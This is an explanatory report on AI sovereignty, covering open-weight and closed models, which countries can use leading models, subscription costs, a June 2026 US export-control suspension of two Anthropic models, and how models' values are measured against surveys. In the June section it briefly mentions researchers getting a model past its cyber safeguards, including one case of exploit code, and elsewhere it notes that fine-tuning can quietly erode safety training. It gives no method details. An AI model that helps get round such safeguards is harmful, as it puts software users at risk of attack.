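# Open-weight models, national AI sovereignty and access to aligned AI: what uneven access means for safety policy

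## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide how people build, use and govern artificial intelligence within its borders, and to keep using it if a supplier withdraws. Interest in it has grown partly because so few countries produce the technology. The United States hosts around 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to the Tony Blair Institute paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). About 160 countries have no data centre built for AI.

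Some ministers and researchers conclude that people in most of the world cannot obtain AI that matches their values. As a remedy, they usually propose either models that anyone may download and change or models that a country builds for itself. Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on what "obtain", "match" and "sovereignty" mean, and all three terms are ambiguous.

### Weights, and who holds them

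Most of the models in dispute are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. These programs store what they have learned in their weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Post-training then refines its behaviour with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Anyone who has the finished weights can run, copy and change the model.

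A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Users reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a stricter description, in which the user sees only the text going in and coming out, and the hidden procedure in between may involve several models, plus processing before and after. Anyone who tests a closed model's values is therefore testing that whole procedure, which the supplier can change.

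An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The same paper's definition also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. The training data may stay private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". Meta's Llama models, for example, are open-weight but not open source, because they come with restrictive licences and without training code. The report lists seven levels of openness: no outside access, access through an app, access through an API, an API with a retraining service, downloadable weights, weights released with data and code but with limits on use, and the same release without limits.

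Licences restrict the use of open-weight models less than they appear to, because users who have the weights on their own machines can use them in ways the licence forbids. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

Adaptation means changing the behavior of an existing model, called the base model. The simplest form is giving the model an instruction, such as telling a chatbot to answer as a teacher in a particular country would. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on additional examples. Continued pre-training also changes the weights, but uses a large body of text, perhaps in a language that the original developer neglected. Researchers can also edit a model's internal workings directly. API customers can give instructions, and some suppliers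 offer fine-tuning on their own terms. The other methods generally require access to the weights.

### An education ministry with four options

Suppose a small country's education ministry wants an AI tutor in its schools. The country has universities and some good engineers, but no company that trains large models. The ministry's options resemble those that *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out for governments. Some of these researchers led the Singaporean and Swiss projects discussed below, so they have both experience and a stake in the matter.

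1. Pay for a foreign API. This is the quickest route and needs almost no hardware. Pupils' questions leave the ministry's own network, though, and the supplier sets the price and can change or suspend the service.
2. Download a foreign open-weight model and run it on machines that the ministry controls. The data stays put and the model changes only when the ministry changes it. The ministry has to find the machines and the staff.
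3. Use an adapted national model, which a domestic institution makes by training a foreign base model further on local material. Taiwan's TAIDE is one. Its developers enhanced Llama with Taiwanese government and media data in a $7.4 million project, as Lawfare reports.
4. Commission a national model trained from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus.

The third and fourth options require very different amounts of computing. Singapore's SEA-LION project, which serves Southeast Asian languages, used about 76,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to further train a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Apertus, at the same size, took about 6 million, or roughly eighty times as many. Published figures like these often leave out the experiments before the final training run. Switzerland also had a new public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips, which few small countries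 have, and the Apertus team says that machine prompted the project.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a specific community or society as a whole. They define safety as being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. In public debate about "aligned AI", people tend to shift from one meaning to the other, so separate terms are useful.

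Value match is how closely a model's answers and conduct fit the values of a given person or population. Safe behaviour means that a model avoids serious harm, deception and resistance to human control, whoever uses it. The same model can fit Norwegians' values well and Indonesians' values badly, but helping people make a nerve agent is unsafe in both countries.

A model can fit a country's needs without having reliable safeguards. Suppose the ministry trains a foreign model further on national textbooks, past exam papers and local literature. The tutor now knows the public holidays and explains the country's history as the curriculum does. The extra training may also have weakened the model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with serious harm), even though nobody on the project meant to change them. Fine-tuning on benign and commonly used datasets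 can erode a model's safety training, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and Özcan and colleagues note that standard evaluations often fail to flag the loss. A pupil who asks this tutor for something dangerous might get help that the original model would have refused to give.

The reverse case, in which a model's safeguards work but it fits local needs poorly, is more familiar. ChatGPT declines many dangerous requests, but a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) pointed out that in 2025 it still wrote "Sea of Japan" for the water that South Korea's government wants people to call the "East Sea". That makes it a poor match for a Korean classroom, although no safeguard has failed. *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025), a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, quotes a similar complaint from Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the programme behind SEA-LION.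 At the launch, Teo criticised the "very particular West Coast American bias" of Western models. This complaint is about fit, and a developer could resolve it completely without making a model any safer.

Value match also depends on whose values are meant. The South Korean government prefers the name "East Sea", and most Koreans presumably agree, but a government, a majority and a religious minority in one country can each want a different tutor. Ray ties the value component of sovereign AI to national or regional political and constitutional values, and warns against confusing sovereign AI with individual rights. This distinction matters in China, where the government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, as *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) records. A model could comply fully with that rule and still be a poor match for many citizens' values.

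### Kinds of access

"Cannot obtain" covers at least six obstacles. A person may lack legal permission to use a model, the money to use it, a version that works in their language, a version capable enough for the task, the right to modify it, or protection against the supplier or its government withdrawing it. People often face some of these obstacles but not others.

The SEA-LION team ran into several of these obstacles in turn, by Lu and colleagues' account. When the project began, the licence on Meta's first LLaMA model ruled out commercial use. Singapore wanted companies to adopt its model, so the team trained two small ones from scratch. By the second version, open models with permissive licences had appeared, but many had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao, so the team turned to continued pre-training. It worked its way up to 70 billion weights. Although the download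 had been free throughout, users in the region then told the team that a model of that size cost too much to run, and the fourth version went down to 27 billion.

Individuals also have some kinds of access and lack others. A teacher who subscribes to a leading closed model has permission and capability and can evidently afford it, but she cannot access the weights and has no recourse if the company leaves the market. Her neighbour, who downloaded an open-weight model last year, can change it at will and nobody can take it back, but it is weaker than hers and he pays for the hardware.

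Holding a model's weights gives only partial protection from cut-off. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, asks what happens to health care or benefit payments when a foreign cloud provider switches off access. Weights help because a developer cannot recall a model after release, but the chips needed to run it may still not arrive. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, report that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia's chips.

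For the ministry, the options trade these kinds of access against one another roughly as follows.

| | Foreign API | Foreign open-weight model | Adapted national model | National model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Supplier's terms | Developer's licence | Licence of the base model still applies | The country's own to give |
| Affordability | Cheap to start; the bill grows with use | No fee, but machines and staff | The same, plus further training | By far the dearest |
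| Usable language | Whatever the supplier supports | Whatever the developer supports, with room to improve | Usually a main purpose | Usually a main purpose, if enough text exists |
| Capability | The best on sale | Somewhat behind the best | Close to that of its base model | Likely the lowest in a small country |
| Right to modify | Instructions, sometimes fine-tuning | Wide, within the licence | Wide, within the licence | Complete |
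| Protection from cut-off | A contract at most | Good for the weights, poor for the chips | Good for the weights, poor for the chips | Good for the weights, poor for the chips |

### From self-sufficiency to a choice of suppliers

Governments that pursue AI sovereignty have different goals. The most demanding is self-sufficiency, where every component, from data centres to models, is domestic. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) calls this the "harder" notion and considers it unfeasible for most countries. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has done much to popularise something close to it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in 2023 that "every region and every country" needs to build sovereign AI. Nvidia has a financial interest in this advice, since Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that such projects bring in roughly $30 billion,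 or 14 per cent of its revenue. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) point out in *Programmable Sovereignty* that if sovereignty is measured by production, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have it.

Other versions of sovereignty require only control over technology that someone else makes. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told governments in February 2026 that they could adopt American technology and still have sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control", according to the blog post *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. The European Union has used the term to mean nearly the opposite, keeping foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can leave either company. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, compares the European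 and Malaysian approaches and finds that Europe's leads to higher costs and weaker capability, while Malaysia's exposes it to both American and Chinese law.

The policy institutes mostly favour the least demanding reading of sovereignty, an assured choice among suppliers. Song and colleagues at the Tony Blair Institute treat sovereignty as a matter of agency and choice, and argue that a country damages its sovereignty by shutting itself off from the best models. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, describes a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies and then spreads them across suppliers and partners. The Stanford researchers refer to the capacity to choose one's dependencies and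 change them if necessary.

This reading suits companies that want to keep selling abroad, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all give money to Brookings. The paper says that donors did not influence its findings, and the cost of the alternative is a strong argument whoever makes it. Still, the Stanford researchers themselves acknowledge a real weakness, which is that a government may feel secure while its vendors keep the leverage. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that this promise amounts to admitting that American law still applies to those services.

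Whether the ministry has AI sovereignty depends on the definition. If sovereignty means self-sufficiency, even a model trained from scratch falls short when it runs on imported chips. Two competing API contracts and a downloaded model in reserve might be enough if sovereignty means assured choice.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that people without a domestic developer lack AI that matches their values can now be put as an argument:

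1. People in countries without a domestic developer depend on foreign models.
2. Those models carry foreign values.
3. Users cannot adapt them enough.
4. A domestic model would match their values better.

Therefore these people lack models that match their values.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a blunt version of the first premise in September 2026 when he said that a country that fails to build AI at home will have to "rent" it from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*). Renting still gives a country access, but that access can be cut off.

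Several sources support the second premise. Anthony argues that models often reflect the priorities of their builders, which makes importing AI wholesale "a troubling strategy for many non-Western countries". She quotes Nigeria's technology minister, Bosun Tijani, who considers AI too consequential to import because it shapes "what you think, how you think, and how you operate". The African Union's AI strategy, which Ray quotes, warns that outside influence through AI may undermine "national sovereignty, Pan-Africanism values and civil liberties". *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in models, puts the premise more technically, saying that a model can be fluent in a language and still reason by another culture's logic.

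For the fourth premise, Lu and colleagues write that owning a model lets an institution keep the model's values consistent with local culture and national norms. This establishes that an owner can set those values, but not how well any owner does so. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), which tested ten models in the languages of six countries, found some home-grown models significantly less accurate than foreign ones.

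Advocates seem least inclined to state the third premise, that foreign models are hard to adapt. Neither Tijani nor the African Union states it in the passages above, so readers have to infer it from their preference for building. Lu and colleagues come close to denying it when they say that a government can take an open base model, keep its general abilities and add local knowledge, norms and constraints.

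The first three premises yield the conclusion, provided that the foreign values differ from the users' own on matters that come up in use. This is more likely in a history lesson than in an algebra lesson. The fourth premise only supports one remedy. The other remedy, open-weight release, works only if people can adapt the models they download, so its supporters need the third premise to be true of closed models and false of open ones. The argument does not address whether models behave safely.

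National models adapted from foreign ones pose the most serious problem. TAIDE and the 70-billion-weight SEA-LION were both built by training Llama further. If that training replaced Llama's values with local ones, then people can adapt foreign models and the third premise is too strong. If it did not, these models still carry foreign values and the fourth premise loses two of its best-known examples. A defender can reply that the third premise concerns ordinary users, and that a schoolteacher typing instructions has far fewer resources than a national institute with 76,000 GPU hours to spend. That reply is fair, but it makes the complaint about who has the means to adapt a model, and a country can supply those means without training a model of its own.

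## Who can use the most capable models, and who can cut them off?

The argument's first premise is that people in countries without a leading developer depend on foreign models. This is largely true of closed models, but most of these people still have access because the leading American companies serve most of the world's countries. Users abroad have no say in whether the service continues, though, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly access could end.

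### The lists of supported countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the places they serve, so readers have to identify excluded places by their absence. OpenAI tells API customers that it keeps no separate list of unsupported countries and that any place not on its list is unsupported.

The lists that the three companies had online between April and June 2026 all left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. About a fifth of humanity lives in these places, mostly in China, which has leading developers of its own. The other 300 million or so people are the clearest cases of having neither a leading developer at home nor permission to use an American one.

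Beyond this common core, the lists differ. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* both omit Venezuela, but Google offers its Gemini API there. Google omits Afghanistan and Myanmar, which OpenAI serves. Anthropic's list is the most restrictive of the three. In April 2026, it also left out thirteen countries on OpenAI's list: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. Most are very poor, and several are at war.

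OpenAI is subject to the same American sanctions and export rules as Anthropic, and it serves all thirteen, so American law does not seem to have kept Claude out of Sudan. Anthropic presumably decided that the risk or the trouble outweighed the business, and a company can reverse that kind of decision quickly. Around 1 May 2026 it opened Claude to Ethiopia, which gave a country of more than 100 million people a leading model without anyone there having to train one. Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reports that developers there had until then relied on workarounds such as VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

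Other exclusions are deliberate, so a growing market will not end them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot buy Claude, even though Singapore is a supported region. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and such companies might use Claude's answers to train rival models, a practice called distillation.

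The companies enforce their lists with fairly ordinary checks. Anthropic requires users to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one (*I don't have a phone number from a supported location*). OpenAI may suspend accounts used from unsupported countries, and it blocks customers who pay with cards from those countries (*ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*). These checks stop a school or a bank more reliably than they stop a determined student with a VPN, because an institution needs invoices and a contract.

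Being on the list does not guarantee access to every product, either. Google's API list has about 230 entries, including the uninhabited Heard Island, but the company added Gemini 3 Pro to its search engine in nearly 120 countries and territories, in English and for paying subscribers, according to Google's *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search*.

### Blocks by the user's own government

Some governments keep foreign models out themselves. China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria all block ChatGPT, according to *Countries where ChatGPT is banned in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. The source is weak, but the claim fits these governments' long record of blocking foreign websites. OpenAI also doesn't serve any of the six countries. If it started serving Iran, an Iranian student would still have to get past her own government's block, and a national model controlled by the same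 government would probably not help her much.

Europe has a much milder version of this problem. Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* reported that Google had not brought the Gemini assistant in its Chrome browser to the European Union by June 2026 because of the EU's data-protection law. Europeans could still use Gemini in other ways, and Google could end the exclusion by building a version that keeps their data in the EU.

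### What access costs

A subscription to Claude Pro cost $20 a month in early 2026, and the Max plan started at $100, according to a guide by the software company Flowith (2026). A year of Pro at that price costs 0.4 per cent of a $60,000 annual income, but 20 per cent of a $1,200 income. OpenAI accepts payment in many local currencies, but *Multi‑currency billing* lists "consistent rates across regions" as one of the company's aims, and consistent rates do not make a subscription more affordable for people on low incomes.

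Free versions make access less uneven, but the strongest models tend to cost extra. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June dispute, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for about a week. After that, they had to buy usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Institutions have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Flowith lists the API price of Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, as $5 per million input tokens (units of text) and $25 per million output tokens. Suppose each pupil using the education ministry's AI tutor sends a million tokens a year, because every new question is sent with the conversation so far, and gets 200,000 back. At $10 per pupil, the ministry would pay $7.5 million a year for 750,000 pupils. That is about as much as Taiwan spent on its whole TAIDE project,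 although Taiwan also has to pay for the machines that run TAIDE. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reduce the bill to $4.5 million. Malawi would find either bill much harder to afford than Norway would.

Figures on use also suggest that money matters more than having a leading AI developer in the country. Anthropic reported that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude in September 2025 came from outside the United States. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so their share of use was about five times their share of population. But in a later count by Anthropic, Australia and New Zealand, which have no leading developer, ranked fourth and eighth in the world for use per person. Australians rank that high even though they depend on foreign models about as completely as Malawians do. These figures cover only one company's product, which is available in fewer countries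 than its rivals.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

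The seriousness of this is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but others can check its claim about the named models. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

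At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people who live in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

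US allies lost access along with everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, was evaluating the models when they were shut down, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In France, politicians on both the far right and the far left raised concerns about dependence on the US. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called AI a matter of national sovereignty and urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

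A second letter on 26 June relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 only. It exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Only American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained the model at that point. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the gap between withdrawal and lifting at 18 days.

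Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had also promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. This bargain also affects users in other countries, but Christakis observes that Washington did not consult its allies or even give them notice.

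### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two powers that Commerce relied on. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that those exports will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

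Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The government does not publish these letters, but Bloomberg obtained this one and printed it on 16 June. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

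Applying the theory to a chatbot takes a further step, because no chip or file leaves the country when a user in Nairobi types a question. Export law covers some transfers that cross no border. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department treated API access to a model as this kind of release.

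Mayer Brown considers that reading novel. The department's own export bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if the department already had that power.

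Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that someone who queries Fable 5 receives only a reply and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, since anyone who collects enough replies can use them to train a model with some of the same abilities. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

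The order's reach was also new. Commerce used a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries to require licences for Canadians and Japanese. The order also controlled models, whereas the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, had covered only their weights.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he thought its legal basis was at least plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building cyberweapons. The published text weakens this defence, because Commerce named two models in the letter and did not single out any type of answer.

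Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, so there was no ruling against Commerce's legal theory, and Commerce remains free to try it again. One of Legion's lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

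### Was the order aimed at foreigners?

Christakis argues that the nationality rule came from the export control statute and was not meant as a "kill switch" against Europe. According to the press accounts he relies on, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, export control was the only tool the administration could use immediately, and it applies to foreign persons.

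This seems right about the motive, but it offers foreign users little reassurance about the future. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig soon advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. If AI developers build such checks into their products, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and American customers would have much less reason to object.

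Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, takes the episode as a reason to use several suppliers. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) argues that restricting one model has much less effect if governments can switch to another. Switching would have worked well enough in June, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were available throughout. It would work less well against an order covering every American developer, because a customer with contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still depend on the US government for access to all three.

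### Models that most people never get

Developers also withhold models on their own initiative. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with unusual hacking ability, to roughly 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. They were meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Within two months they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

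On 2 June Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. A person familiar with the matter named fourteen of the countries to the Financial Times, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), five are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea), and the last is Canada. All fourteen are friendly to the United States, and all but India are rich. None is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

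Less is certain about governments' access. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reported, from unnamed sources, that Anthropic planned to give access to the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), to NATO and to the Korean groups Samsung and SK. Anthropic has not confirmed these plans.

The selection criteria would favour large countries even if Anthropic ignored politics. Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A national bank in Laos could never meet that standard, however badly it needed help, though it would benefit if a partner fixed a flaw in software the bank also used. The bank could not appeal either, and Microsoft, which offers the model through its cloud service, tells customers that access is "granted solely at Anthropic's discretion".

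That discretion is limited because the US government also influences these decisions. The Next Web reports that the administration opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, kept using it. On 30 June, after the export controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other domestic and international partners could have Mythos 5. Another developer launched a new generation of models on 26 June and, at the government's request, gave them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step". The company was not compelled to do this, because an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for such cooperation. A foreign customer waiting for access would struggle to tell whether the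 company or the government was keeping it out.

Staged release matters less for ordinary uses. The public got Fable 5 about two months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards block hacking but not uses such as teaching algebra, so staging only briefly delayed the education ministry's tutor. But a hospital trying to secure its network still lacked the abilities it most wanted.

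### Four causes and their remedies

People lack access to the most capable models for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Example | Who could end it | Would an open-weight model help? | Would a national model help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's choice | Claude in Sudan, April 2026 | The company | Yes, given machines to run it | Yes, at far greater cost |
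| The supplier's government | Fable 5 everywhere, June 2026 | The US government or its courts | Yes, once users have the weights | Yes, while chips keep arriving |
| The user's own government | ChatGPT in Iran | That government | Only for people who can get round the block | Hardly, if the same government controls it |
| Poverty | A $240 subscription on an income of $1,200 | Anyone willing to cut the price or pay it | It removes the fee but not the cost of machines | Only if the state pays for its use |

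Advocates of open weights and national models tend to worry that the supplier's government will cut off access, and both remedies make sense as insurance against that. The fallback model has to be good enough to use, but a user who switches to a weaker model for 18 days loses less than one who relies on it all year to avoid the risk. For people excluded by a company's choice or by price, offering the models in more countries or subsidizing access would do more, and sooner.

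The causes can also affect the same people at once. Anthropic opened Claude to Ethiopians in May 2026, and six weeks later a US government order cut off their access to the company's best public model for the rest of June. Throughout this time, a $20 monthly subscription cost more than most Ethiopians could spare.

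## Whose values do widely used models express?

The argument's second premise, that foreign models carry foreign values, is true for most of the world, though "foreign" is slightly misleading. Unless instructed otherwise, widely used models tend to answer like people in rich, secular and socially liberal countries, whether their developer is American, French or Chinese. Many Americans would not recognise these values as their own either. American and Chinese models differ most clearly on Chinese politics, where Chinese law restricts what a model may say.

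### How values get into a model

Models first pick up values from their training text, and whoever publishes most has the most influence on that text. Governments publish a great deal. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text for passages that overlap with news articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of those searched, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

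Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on such text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Consistent with this, commercial American models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers, and found that models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This result is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who write to an American chatbot in their own language may get answers that reflect some of their own government's slant as well as Silicon Valley's.

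Post-training adds the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers, and some developers also train on written rules. Anthropic's researchers described both for an early model in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The rules were a short list of principles. Some came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and some encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers were surprised to find that the amount of training on raters' preferences had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. If that holds for other models, the mostly English training text may matter more than the raters, and hiring raters from more countries would change models' opinions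 less than one might hope.

The law where a developer works also shapes its models, most directly in China. After training, a developer can add instructions and filters, which may quickly change a model's answers.

### Putting survey questions to a model

To measure value match, researchers usually take questions from an international opinion survey, put them to a model and compare its answers with those of the people surveyed. Durmus and colleagues assembled 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries, and called the collection GlobalOpinionQA. For each question they recorded how much probability the model gave to each answer and what share of a country's respondents chose it. They then calculated a similarity score, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

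similarity = 1 − √( ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M) )

P stands for the country's shares, Q for the model's, and M for the average of the two. D(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all the answers. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no answer in common score 0.

Suppose a country splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question and the model answers 95/5.

| | Yes | No | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
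| Country (P) | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1 |
| Model (Q) | 0.950 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Average (M) | 0.775 | 0.225 | 1 |
| P × log₂(P/M) | −0.222 | 0.332 | 0.110 |
| Q × log₂(Q/M) | 0.279 | −0.108 | 0.171 |

Half of 0.110 plus half of 0.171 is about 0.141. The square root of that is 0.375, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of 0.625. A country's full score is the average similarity over all the questions.

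A second model that answers 40/60 would score 0.83, even though it puts the majority on the wrong side. The measure heavily penalises overconfident answers, which models often give. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, and it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy. The model was closer to the Americans, but still about 40 percentage points away.

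### What current models answer

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus against the World Values Survey in 40 countries. It used the ten indicators behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places societies on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

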